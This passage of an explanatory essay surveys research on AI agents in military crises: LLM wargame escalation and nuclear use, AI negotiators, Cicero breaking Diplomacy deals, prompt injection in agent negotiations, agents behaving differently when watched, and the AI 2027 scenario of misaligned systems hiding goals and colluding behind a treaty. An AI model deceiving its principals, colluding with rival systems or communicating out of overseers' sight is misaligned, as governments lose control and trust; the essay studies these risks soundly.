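Claude's game went the opposite way. By turn 5, one copy was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat, and it reasoned that it could not win a purely conventional contest. On turn 7, it threatened the enemy's major cities while the other copy threatened only its opponent's forces, and it won by a knockout. Payne attributes the game's speed to each copy believing the other's threats and escalating instead of backing down. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible and did not escalate this way, so credibility can't explain the difference by itself. The crisis scenario may have contributed, since the rising power was told that this was its moment to challenge the established order.

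### What changed when the models had a deadline

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and their results differed sharply from those of the open-ended games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 to 200 on the ladder, and it reached the level of nuclear use in every deadline game.

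In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover. It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose the tactical strikes that the accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had just predicted a conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

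This resembles a truce breaking down when both sides know its end date, but there was no truce here, because GPT-5.2's opponents had been pressing throughout. The models also knew that the open-ended games would stop after 40 turns. GPT-5.2 did not strike on the last turn of its game against itself, even though one copy was behind, so knowing when play would end was evidently not enough to make it attack.

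The wording of the scenarios may account for much of the change. Leaders were told in one deadline scenario that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the minerals scenario, which contained no such encouragement, so the encouragement can't be the whole cause. But leaders in that scenario were told that whoever was behind at the deadline would lose everything. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of a first-strike crisis with no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated. Those rounds would be a cleaner comparison, but they aren't among the nine open-ended games that the paper lists.

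Whatever the cause, months of quiet from an agent are poor evidence of what it will do in the last week before a ceasefire takes effect. This is true of a government's own agent as well as the enemy's.

### Why the models escalate

Other researchers have seen much less nuclear use than Payne did. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict went nuclear.

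League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, cause the escalation. They were responding in part to an essay in *War on the Rocks* by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text. Panda and Reddie describe it as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies", with relatively little reasoning about how to de-escalate. Payne also suggests that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because RLHF rewarded it for avoiding aggressive answers, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

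League and Dawson concede that a few runs of each version can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways. Players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they had no assigned goals. The quiet in the first two versions wasn't an unintended agreement, since neither player had orders that a truce would have kept it from carrying out. In the third version, giving one side a new objective was enough to end the quiet. That fits the result from the repeated game that a truce needs both mandates to favour it.

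Two studies of single decisions help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the set-up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation questions, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent.

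This can be consistent with Payne's 95 per cent because Payne counted games, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 moves. If each move carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of 31-move games would include it. Small differences between single answers can therefore become large ones over a long crisis.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a much starker choice. The model advises the only nuclear power in a contest over resources, on the last of ten rounds. Its leaders expect it to win, and a launch would destroy the other side, which could not retaliate. Touchent varied whether the model's side was losing badly, level, or so far ahead that a launch was unnecessary.

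GPT-5.2 took part in both studies as well as in Payne's tournament, which makes it possible to follow one model through several set-ups.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Against itself, no deadline | No move above a nuclear announcement in 40 turns |
| Payne | Against other models, with a deadline | Reached the level of nuclear use in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options, no opponent that answers | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
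| Touchent | One move, told to win, enemy cannot retaliate | Launched in every English-language run |

A fixed disposition to escalate, whether from training text or anything else, can't produce that range, which supports League and Dawson. But the objective doesn't explain everything. With the same English prompt and the same expectation of winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing. Most plausibly, training determines how a model responds to an objective, and the objective determines whether that response involves nuclear weapons. An experiment that varied the model, the goals and the available moves separately could test this, but nobody has run one yet.

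### Unsteady partners

A truce depends on each side being predictable, and models often aren't. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent would find it hard to tell such a random change from a deliberate breach. The models' answers also varied with the state they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

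The language a model reasons in can matter even more. In Touchent's evenly matched contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs with an English prompt and 17 per cent with a Japanese one. When the model's side was far ahead, adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to an English prompt cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often raised moral concerns that the prompt had not mentioned. Most of the non-Claude models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

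This weakens the argument that two armies using the same model will make the same choice. If an English-language copy and a Japanese-language copy of Sonnet each faced the level contest independently, they would make the same choice only about 22 per cent of the time. In the river game, copies had to make the same choice at least 71 per cent of the time for cooperation to occur. Rival armies would often instruct their agents in different languages, though Touchent tested only English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

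Neither study can show conditional restraint, because no opponent responds to the model's choice. The benchmark contains a small hint of it in a set of questions about whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra option and asked for an alternative. The models took that option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The sample is tiny, and an official treaty is not a truce between agents, but the models often proposed the kind of terms that sustain a truce when they could avoid a plain yes or no.

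Restraint in a crisis also didn't predict willingness to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on the escalation questions, yet it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. An army that chose a model for its caution could not assume that the model would be inclined either to make agreements or to avoid them.

### Turning the violence down by instruction

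Elbaum and Panter argue that alarm over escalation is premature because users can reduce escalation with little effort. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, playing all eight nations. They then changed one thing at a time and ran the game ten times for each change. In this table, temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

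| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh aims against the enemy's likely reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to think through ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last of these prompts added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800, and nuclear attacks disappeared from the runs that used it. Escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version. On the final day it reached 6.5 with this prompt and 11.1 without it.

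The result is useful for anyone worried about nuclear war, but it leaves out the harm that matters to the western government on the river. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their set-up doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that stopped pressing an enemy it needed to press would count as a success. They also gave all eight nations the same instruction, and a penalty for attacking can produce an unwanted truce when every side is under it. If only one side had received the instruction, the others might have taken advantage, as Claude did with GPT-5.2. The scores can't show whether the calmer nations were responding to each other's restraint or each following its own instruction.

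The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released newer ones since. These three made only single decisions, with no opponent to respond. In the games where rivals did respond to each other, the agents did not act for a government with interests of its own that a truce could damage.

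## Sending AI agents to negotiate

The rival leaders in Payne's tournament could announce their intentions, but they couldn't make an offer and wait for a reply. Negotiating agents can do both. On the river, two agents could agree by message to stop shelling on Monday, leave every brigade where it stands and exchange prisoners a week later. They could never have conveyed the condition about the brigades, the one the western government needed, through silence alone.

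In talks, an agent can also promise something its government would have refused, or draft a forty-page agreement overnight that a minister signs without understanding all of it. Nobody has reported an AI agent negotiating with an enemy, so the evidence comes from the theory of war between human governments, a board game, shopping experiments, published scenarios and treaty law.

### Why governments fight when a better deal exists

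War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so both should prefer to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they often don't. Suppose a disputed valley is worth 100 points, West has a 60 per cent chance of taking all of it by force, and a war would cost each side 10 points. West can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting, and East 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives West between 50 and 70 points is better than war for both. In general, if p is West's chance of winning and c is each side's cost as a share of the prize, West's share x can be anywhere in the range

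p − c(West) ≤ x ≤ p + c(East).

A deal that both sides prefer to war exists whenever war causes losses, the prize can be divided and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon found two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one.

One is private information. Suppose West has a secret missile that raises its real chance of winning to 85 per cent. West will refuse anything below 75 points, but East still thinks West's chance is 60 per cent and will give up no more than 70. West could announce the missile, but it would have reason to say the same if it had no missile. Proving that the missile exists would convince East, but would also help East build a defence.

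The other is a commitment problem. Suppose both sides know that West's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent once it rearms. West can promise to respect today's border, but later it could demand at least 80 points and leave East with 20 at most, while East can expect 30 by fighting now.

Powell (2006) argued that disputes over something nobody can divide, such as a holy site, are also commitment problems rather than a third reason. The two sides could avoid war by drawing lots for the site, with odds that match their strength, but the loser would have no reason to hand it over.

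### What AI negotiators could change, and what it would cost

AI agents might help with the secret missile. Both governments could open their files to a jointly trusted program that reports only whether there is a deal both would accept, then erases what it has read. But East could still infer something about West's strength from a yes or no, and the two enemies would first have to agree on the program. An agent may also be worse than an ambassador at keeping its government's secrets. If East stole a copy of West's agent, it could bargain with the copy ten thousand times and learn the worst terms the agent would accept.

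An agent could also make a more binding promise than a president can, if East could inspect its program and confirm that it would respect the border after West rearmed. West's government would have to give up the power to change the agent's orders, because East would trust the promise less if West could override it.

AI may equally make the obstacles worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to states racing to build AI far more capable than people, and concludes that both obstacles, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expected its rival to win such a race would be in the same position as East before West rearmed.

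### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planning program inferred other players' intentions from their messages and chose moves, and the language model then wrote messages to further the plan. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, reported that Cicero scored more than double the human average over 40 anonymous online games and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once.

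Meta's team tried to build Cicero as an honest negotiator, whose messages would match the moves it was planning at the time. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive systems, disputes that they succeeded. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. The survey also describes a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep. Intentions are hard to establish from a transcript, but the broken demilitarised zone is a problem whether or not Cicero meant to keep the agreement. Cicero's mandate was to win, and it had no French government behind it that might have wanted the zone to last.

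Although Cicero broke deals, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that in about two dozen further games with people, it won through tactics and was poor at deception and persuasion.

Ordinary language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they played mostly against two small models, Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small. They broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept promises of defence or neutrality more often. A truce on the river requires neutrality, and an agent can keep that promise by doing nothing. However, the models betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than they betrayed other players, and armies facing each other across a river are neighbours. The models are now old and their opponents were weak, so the percentages are less useful than the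 overall pattern.

### Agents that bargain for somebody else

In shopping experiments, AI agents do act for principals, who sometimes lose money. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study, used language models as both buyers and sellers in consumer sales. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, and different models got significantly different results for their users.

Users with weaker agents might not find out that they got a worse deal. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People with the stronger model got better terms, but people with the weaker one didn't seem to notice. A government would find it even harder to tell whether its agent had negotiated a poor ceasefire, because there are no market prices to compare it with.

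Instructions can matter as well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially with the person the agent represented. The paper itself studies agents that bargain over supply contracts when each side has private information. It compares them with the theoretical solution of the game to show which agents create value, which give it away to the other side, and which destroy it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. In a war, nobody can calculate that solution, because the governments disagree about what the valley is worth and who would win it.

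An enemy would also attack the agent itself. In a 2025 competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, but some entrants used prompt injection, planting commands in messages for the other side's agent to follow. A military agent that reads the enemy's proposals could be tricked in the same way into an agreement that only the enemy's government intended.

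Sitting in on one session might not show a commander much about how the agents negotiate in the others either. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents negotiate differently when the user is present.

### Commitments made before the talks begin

In June 2026, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* described how agents might use binding promises. The model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. In it, two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before talks start, each can commit to a bargaining program, a procedure that uses information about the other's program to set what the agent will demand and what it will do if talks fail. Talks begin once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The agents split the resource if their demands are compatible. If they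 aren't, for example because Alice insists on 50 per cent and Bob on 70, each turns to its fallback, which may be war.

Programs can make conditional commitments. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Rushing to make a rigid demand is therefore not always the best strategy. Alice may also refuse to learn what Bob has committed to, because he gains nothing from a threat that can't influence her. But Bob may do the same, and then neither would learn in time that their demands clash.

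In the model, every commitment is fully credible and neither side has private information, which removes one of Fearon's two obstacles. DiGiovanni doesn't expect relaxing these assumptions to change which remedies look most promising, though nobody has tested this on military agents. The model also leaves out the choices of the people who build the agents. A commander would want to know who approved Alice's program, because an agent that commits itself before anyone reviews the terms has already limited what its government can get.

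### Instructing both agents to fail cheaply

Governments could also arrange for failed talks to do less harm. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. They call it safe if the principals can be sure of this without knowing how their agents will play.

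Suppose each of two agents can demand an island or yield it, and a clash means war. The governments agree on a substitute for the war, in which both sides withdraw and the island stays empty. West's points come first:

| What the agents choose | Original result | Result with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only West demands | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Only East demands | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
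| Both demand | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |

No row is worse for either side, and the last row is better for both. But the governments gain only if the agents bargain as though a clash still lost them 5 points. In the balanced equilibrium of the original game, each agent demands a quarter of the time, they clash in 1 case out of 16, and each government averages 1.75 points. If the substitute replaces war and the agents keep to those choices, the average rises to about 2.06. If the agents instead respond to the milder outcome, each demands two-thirds of the time, they clash in 4 cases out of 9, and the average falls to 1.33, which is worse for both governments than the original game with war.

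The agents therefore need a surrogate goal, which makes them treat the harmless outcome as if it were the harmful one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the underlying assumption formally. Write Π(G) for the outcome that the agents reach in game G. If G and a second game G′ have the same structure and neither contains a move that is always worse than another, then some matching φ between their outcomes satisfies

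φ(Π(G)) = Π(G′).

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains how one game can be preferable to another even if nobody knows which of several possible outcomes the players would reach in either. The argument assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way.

In another version, the agents keep their original goals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) adds a renegotiation step to each agent's program. The programs first compute what they would have done without this step, and if the result is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both.

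Either way, each government must trust that the other's agent has the agreed instructions and that the other's army will withdraw, which brings back the commitment problem. If they can trust each other on both points, the cooperation between the agents is intended. Leaving the island empty would be an unintended agreement, though probably a welcome one, if the agents had come up with the idea themselves.

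### The treaty in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has two endings. In both, the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal behind a public peace treaty.

In the darker ending, AI Futures Project imagines that neither system shares its government's goals. Each encourages its own side to arm, and then the two propose a peace treaty to avoid fighting each other. Under the treaty, both countries agree to replace their systems with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems design together and whose supposed goal is for both nations to flourish. Consensus-1 instead inherits the goals of the two systems, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

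In the gentler ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal. China's DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray its government for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty is a decoy, and the mechanism that enforces it also enforces the private deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, so only the Chinese government ends up with a deal it did not intend.

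In the scenario, Consensus-1 is meant to solve Fearon's commitment problem. Both countries gradually install chips that can run only the new system. If one side breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's.

The story needs a long chain of assumptions:

- Both governments take their systems' advice so regularly that the systems in effect conduct the talks.
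- At least one system has lasting goals of its own and can hide them from every test.
- The systems can communicate without their overseers understanding, in one version through euphemisms in public documents.
- They can build a successor that reliably carries out the deal, which AI Futures Project says is impossible today.
- Each expects more from its share than from fighting or waiting.
- Neither government backs out before most of the chips have changed.

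The agents' unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face incident slightly supports the third assumption, although those agents belonged to the same company. No comparable evidence supports the fourth assumption.

Gatlen accepts in *AI 2027 response* that the two systems might gain by cooperating, but doubts that they could do so. A weaker system couldn't check whether a much stronger one was cheating in the design of their successor. Extracting one system's values and combining them with another's might take years, during which people might grow suspicious. This last difficulty affects the darker ending more, because in the gentler one Consensus-1 only has to enforce a treaty.

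Gatlen also considers a simpler deal. If war had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both systems, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the American one in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the Chinese one in control, they could instead draw lots, with an 80 per cent chance of control for the American system and 20 per cent for the Chinese one. This would double each system's chance of control. Powell discussed this kind of lottery, and Gatlen's version fails for the same reason, because somebody would have to make the loser accept deletion.

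Other critics of AI 2027 mostly argue about its endings. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the darker ending the only realistic path and says the gentler one contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that defences against disease and other attacks would improve along with the weapons. If he is right, the systems would find it harder to betray humanity, but they could still cheat both governments through a private deal.

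AI Futures Project has since written a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which three AI systems divide space behind an arms-control treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, says the events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, though similar ones often come up in the group's tabletop exercises. These scenarios show how such a deal could work, but they aren't evidence that one is likely.

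The same group is less confident about treaties between people. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that *AI 2040*'s own analysis gives that agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years. He objects that a shared interest doesn't by itself give both sides reason to keep a bargain. The same objection would apply to an agreement between two AI systems unless they could build something like Consensus-1.

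### What treaty law does about a delegate without authority

Governments have long had to deal with envoys who exceed their instructions. The main rules for such cases are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States never ratified it but treats many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 7, a person can represent a state in concluding a treaty if they have "full powers", a document from the competent authority, or if practice or other circumstances show that the states intended to do without one. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document. The article refers to persons, so an AI agent probably can't hold full powers. It could still write the text, and once a foreign minister has validly consented to a treaty, the state is bound regardless of who drafted it.

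Under Article 8, an act by an envoy with no authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. When the International Law Commission drafted this rule, it cited a delegate who in 1951 signed a convention on the naming of cheeses on behalf of both Norway and Sweden, although only Norway had authorised him. The commission thought that a state could confirm such an act by behaving as if it were valid. A government that learned of a truce its AI agent had made without authority, and then demanded that the enemy respect it, might therefore have trouble disowning it later.

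Article 47 is stricter. Suppose West authorises a general to agree to a ceasefire of up to 30 days, and the general signs for 90. West can't escape the treaty by citing the 30-day limit unless it told East about the limit before the general gave consent. If courts ever applied this rule to AI agents by analogy, a secret limit in an agent's mandate would not protect the government.

Many treaties also need ratification, a separate act by which the state confirms its consent after signature. This gives ministers and often a legislature time to read the text. It would stop most unauthorised bargains that an agent put in writing, but it wouldn't have stopped the treaty in *AI 2027*, which both governments approved without being able to tell what Consensus-1 would do.

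The convention applies only to written agreements between states. If two agents have simply stopped shelling, there is no text to reject. West's government is free to order its agent to start again, but by then the enemy brigades may already have gone north.

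## Judging whether an unintended agreement makes war more or less likely

When the western government discovers the truce on the river, it must decide whether to end it. The shelling held enemy brigades in place, but on any night it could have hit a hospital or a headquarters and widened the war. The truce reduces that risk but creates others. Nobody has measured either effect for AI agents, so the evidence comes from limited wars between human governments, wargames with human players and a comparison with stock markets. All the numbers about the river are invented.

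### How a truce can calm a crisis

A quiet front gives both sides fewer chances to make a mistake, and it gives their leaders time. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling thought that people despaired of controlling a nuclear war mainly because it would be so fast. If such a war destroyed one city a week, or even one an hour, no responsible leader could ignore the chance of stopping it before all the cities were destroyed.

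Schelling also argued that enemies can limit a war without a treaty. In Korea, by his account, the United States didn't bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and the other side didn't bomb American bases in Japan or the vital area around Pusan in South Korea. Within those limits, both armies fought as hard as they could. He concluded that enemies in such a war bargain over how to fight it as well as who wins. Each side keeps to the limits because the other could drop them too. Limits can also grow stronger with time, and he believed that leaving nuclear weapons unused in Korea made them harder to use in later wars.

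Some of these limits may have simpler causes. One of Isegoria's readers argues that armies in the Second World War avoided gas because it was rarely worth carrying. Gas shells mainly forced the enemy to work in masks, and most gunners would have preferred another crate of high explosive. If so, each side avoided gas for its own reasons. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* criticizes the bargaining model more broadly for presupposing that enemies share a process for reaching agreements.

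A truce between agents only partly fits Schelling's theory. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) counts a state's behaviour as tacit bargaining when the state means it to influence another state's choices, and neither government meant the truce on the river to do that. The truce still reduces incidents, whoever decided to stop firing, because fewer shells land. But the leaders learn nothing reliable about each other from it, whereas in Korea each government could treat the other's restraint as a deliberate decision.

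A government can also get some of this safety without any agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that expert players in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected the rules or later broke them. Such rules would stay in force after an enemy breach, unlike restraint that depends on the enemy's compliance.

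### How the same truce can add danger

One side may lose ground slowly while its agent keeps to the truce. Suppose East moves its guns 100 metres closer to the river each night, and West's agent counts only shelling as an attack. After 30 nights, the guns can reach 3 kilometres further into western territory, though no single move broke the truce. Schelling discussed these "salami tactics", which Athenarium's summary of his book describes as a way of undermining thresholds and red lines. GPT-5.2 gave up a little territory in its 40-turn game against itself without ever responding forcefully. The danger of war comes when West's government notices, because it may try to reverse a month of small moves with one large attack rather than accept the loss and invite more.

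Leaders may also misjudge the enemy because they don't know that the machines caused the calm. Western ministers might order an offensive because they think East is exhausted, or withdraw troops because they think it wants peace, when the eastern government may have made no decision at all.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suggests how leaders might act when they don't understand a rival's AI. In its games, held in early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security made decisions for a nuclear-armed state whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. Whatever the players did, the rival moved from a crisis to limited strikes on the ally, and then to heavy conventional strikes on both countries. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same information,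 except that only one group knew the extent of the rival's AI capabilities.

The groups didn't differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how much nuclear risk they saw. In the last round, however, the group that didn't know about the rival's AI chose a significantly harder conventional response, hoping that a strong blow would prevent worse fighting. In the first round, 60 per cent of that group's choices were medium-strength moves to test the rival, compared with 36 per cent of the other group's.

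CSIS took the lack of a difference in strategy as evidence that AI isn't escalatory in itself, but the experiment couldn't test that claim because both groups faced a rival that used AI. With only 29 players, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Its result on uncertainty is more relevant to the river. A government that sees an unexplained quiet, and doesn't know how far the enemy relies on agents, is in much the same position as the uninformed group. It might launch a raid to find out more, which could end the truce.

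Deterrence may weaken if the enemy learns that the restraint is automatic. Governments deter partly because nobody, including the governments themselves, knows exactly what they will do when provoked. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* describes crisis models based on this idea, in which a player never chooses war but takes a step that makes it more likely to start by itself. If West's agent holds whenever it sees no shelling, East can move its guns forward without that risk. But the agent's predictability strengthens deterrence against shelling, because East can be sure of a reply. The overall effect depends on what the mandate counts as an attack and whether East has learned this.

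Finally, the truce may end suddenly. A deadline could end it, as GPT-5.2's behavior suggests: the model turned to nuclear strikes late in games it had played with restraint. A commander might order an attack without knowing that a truce existed. A software update might install a model that has no record of the truce, and updates could become the most common cause in an army that wants every new model within 30 days of release. The enemy would see a barrage after months of quiet, but not the reason for it.

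That contrast can make the reply harsher. In an example from Schelling, Syrian artillery had often shelled Israeli military outposts, and Israel had answered with ground fire. When the Syrians fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel used aircraft. Schelling's informants said an important reason was the view that a serious departure from routine deserved a departure in return. On the river, a barrage that was ordinary in the first week could bring a missile strike in the third month, because by then it would be a departure from routine.

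### Allies who were counting on the attacks

Suppose a small ally of West has left a mountain pass lightly defended because western shelling was supposed to keep East's brigades on the river. When the brigades reach the pass, the ally will reasonably suspect that West has made a separate deal. West will find this hard to deny, since its agent did stop firing. The ally might then make its own peace with East, or attack while it still can. Other countries that depend on West's protection may begin to doubt that protection too.

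Researchers have studied how autonomous systems affect promises to defend allies, but not how truces between those systems would affect them. RAND, an American research institute, warned in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that autonomous systems could affect a country's ability to reassure its allies. Its wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. If that is right, an ally may care less about whether machines are defending it than about whether those machines will fight.

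*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. It advises the United States to make its commitments more credible by improving its prospects in war and lowering the cost of mobilising. An agent that holds fire when an ally needs it to attack would damage that credibility, however good the weapons were.

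### The opposite fear: war at machine speed

Many writers on military AI worry that agents will escalate too fast for people to stop them. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the extreme case a "flash war". He set out the argument in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and developed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Faster decisions win battles, so each side has reason to take people out of the process, even if the machines decide less well. The machines then respond to each other in ways neither side planned, too fast for people to intervene.

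His model is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading programs contributed to a collapse in American share prices. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the crash lasted 15 minutes and erased about $1 trillion, although most of that value returned the same day. Stock exchanges responded with "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urges military leaders to learn from this response. Scharre doubts that circuit breakers can work between armies, because an exchange has authority over all its traders but nobody can order a pause in a war.

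He also accepts that physical distance limits the danger. Cyberattacks can unfold in minutes, but in his estimate an exchange of missiles might last several hours. He expects large battles to become too fast for humans to control in 30 or 40 years, and cyber conflict much sooner. Militaries may delegate decisions earlier than that, given the American plans for targeting options within seconds, but shells and aircraft will still need time to arrive.

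RAND's wargame, which set China against the United States and Japan in a future where all three used many autonomous systems, shows in more detail how escalation might happen. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the two allies held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. China then blockaded Japan, but on instructions from its AI it sent only one destroyer to one port, which baffled the Americans, and the blockade failed.

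China turned to submarine warfare, which led to the sinking of an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering attacking China's aircraft carriers.

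RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In this game, misunderstanding seems to have contributed at least as much. The one-destroyer blockade was a small step, but the Americans couldn't tell what it meant. Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft also seemed low-risk until they provoked an attack on a crewed submarine. This was a single game in an exploratory study, and different players might have reached a different outcome.

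The study judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. This helps explain a dispute described by The Forge, an Australian defence publication. Supporters say autonomous systems calm conflicts by keeping soldiers out of danger, while critics call them destabilising. Both could be right, but about forces that divide these roles differently. At the river, agents give the orders and soldiers hold both banks, which is the combination the study judged most likely to escalate.

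Agents of this kind might never form a truce. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird warns that a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat an enemy's slowdown as an opening. An eastern agent programmed this way would have attacked when West ran short of ammunition.

### When both fears apply to the same agents

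The two fears can apply to a single pair of agents, because a truce depends on how they respond to quiet and a spiral depends on how they respond to attack. Suppose each agent holds while the other holds, and answers any attack with k times as many shells. If a faulty order sends 10 shells across the river, the size of the attack after n replies is

10 × kⁿ.

With k at 0.8, the exchange falls below one shell after 11 replies, but with k at 1.2 it reaches 383 shells after 20 replies and is still growing. If the agents answer once a night, those 20 replies take almost three weeks, and somebody will probably step in. If they answer every five minutes, people have only an hour and forty minutes to do so. Both pairs of agents would have looked equally peaceful until the faulty order, so we can't use a long quiet period to predict how agents will behave once it ends.

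| | Replies smaller than the attack | Replies larger than the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents hold while the other holds** | A truce that survives an accident | A truce that one accident can turn into a spiral |
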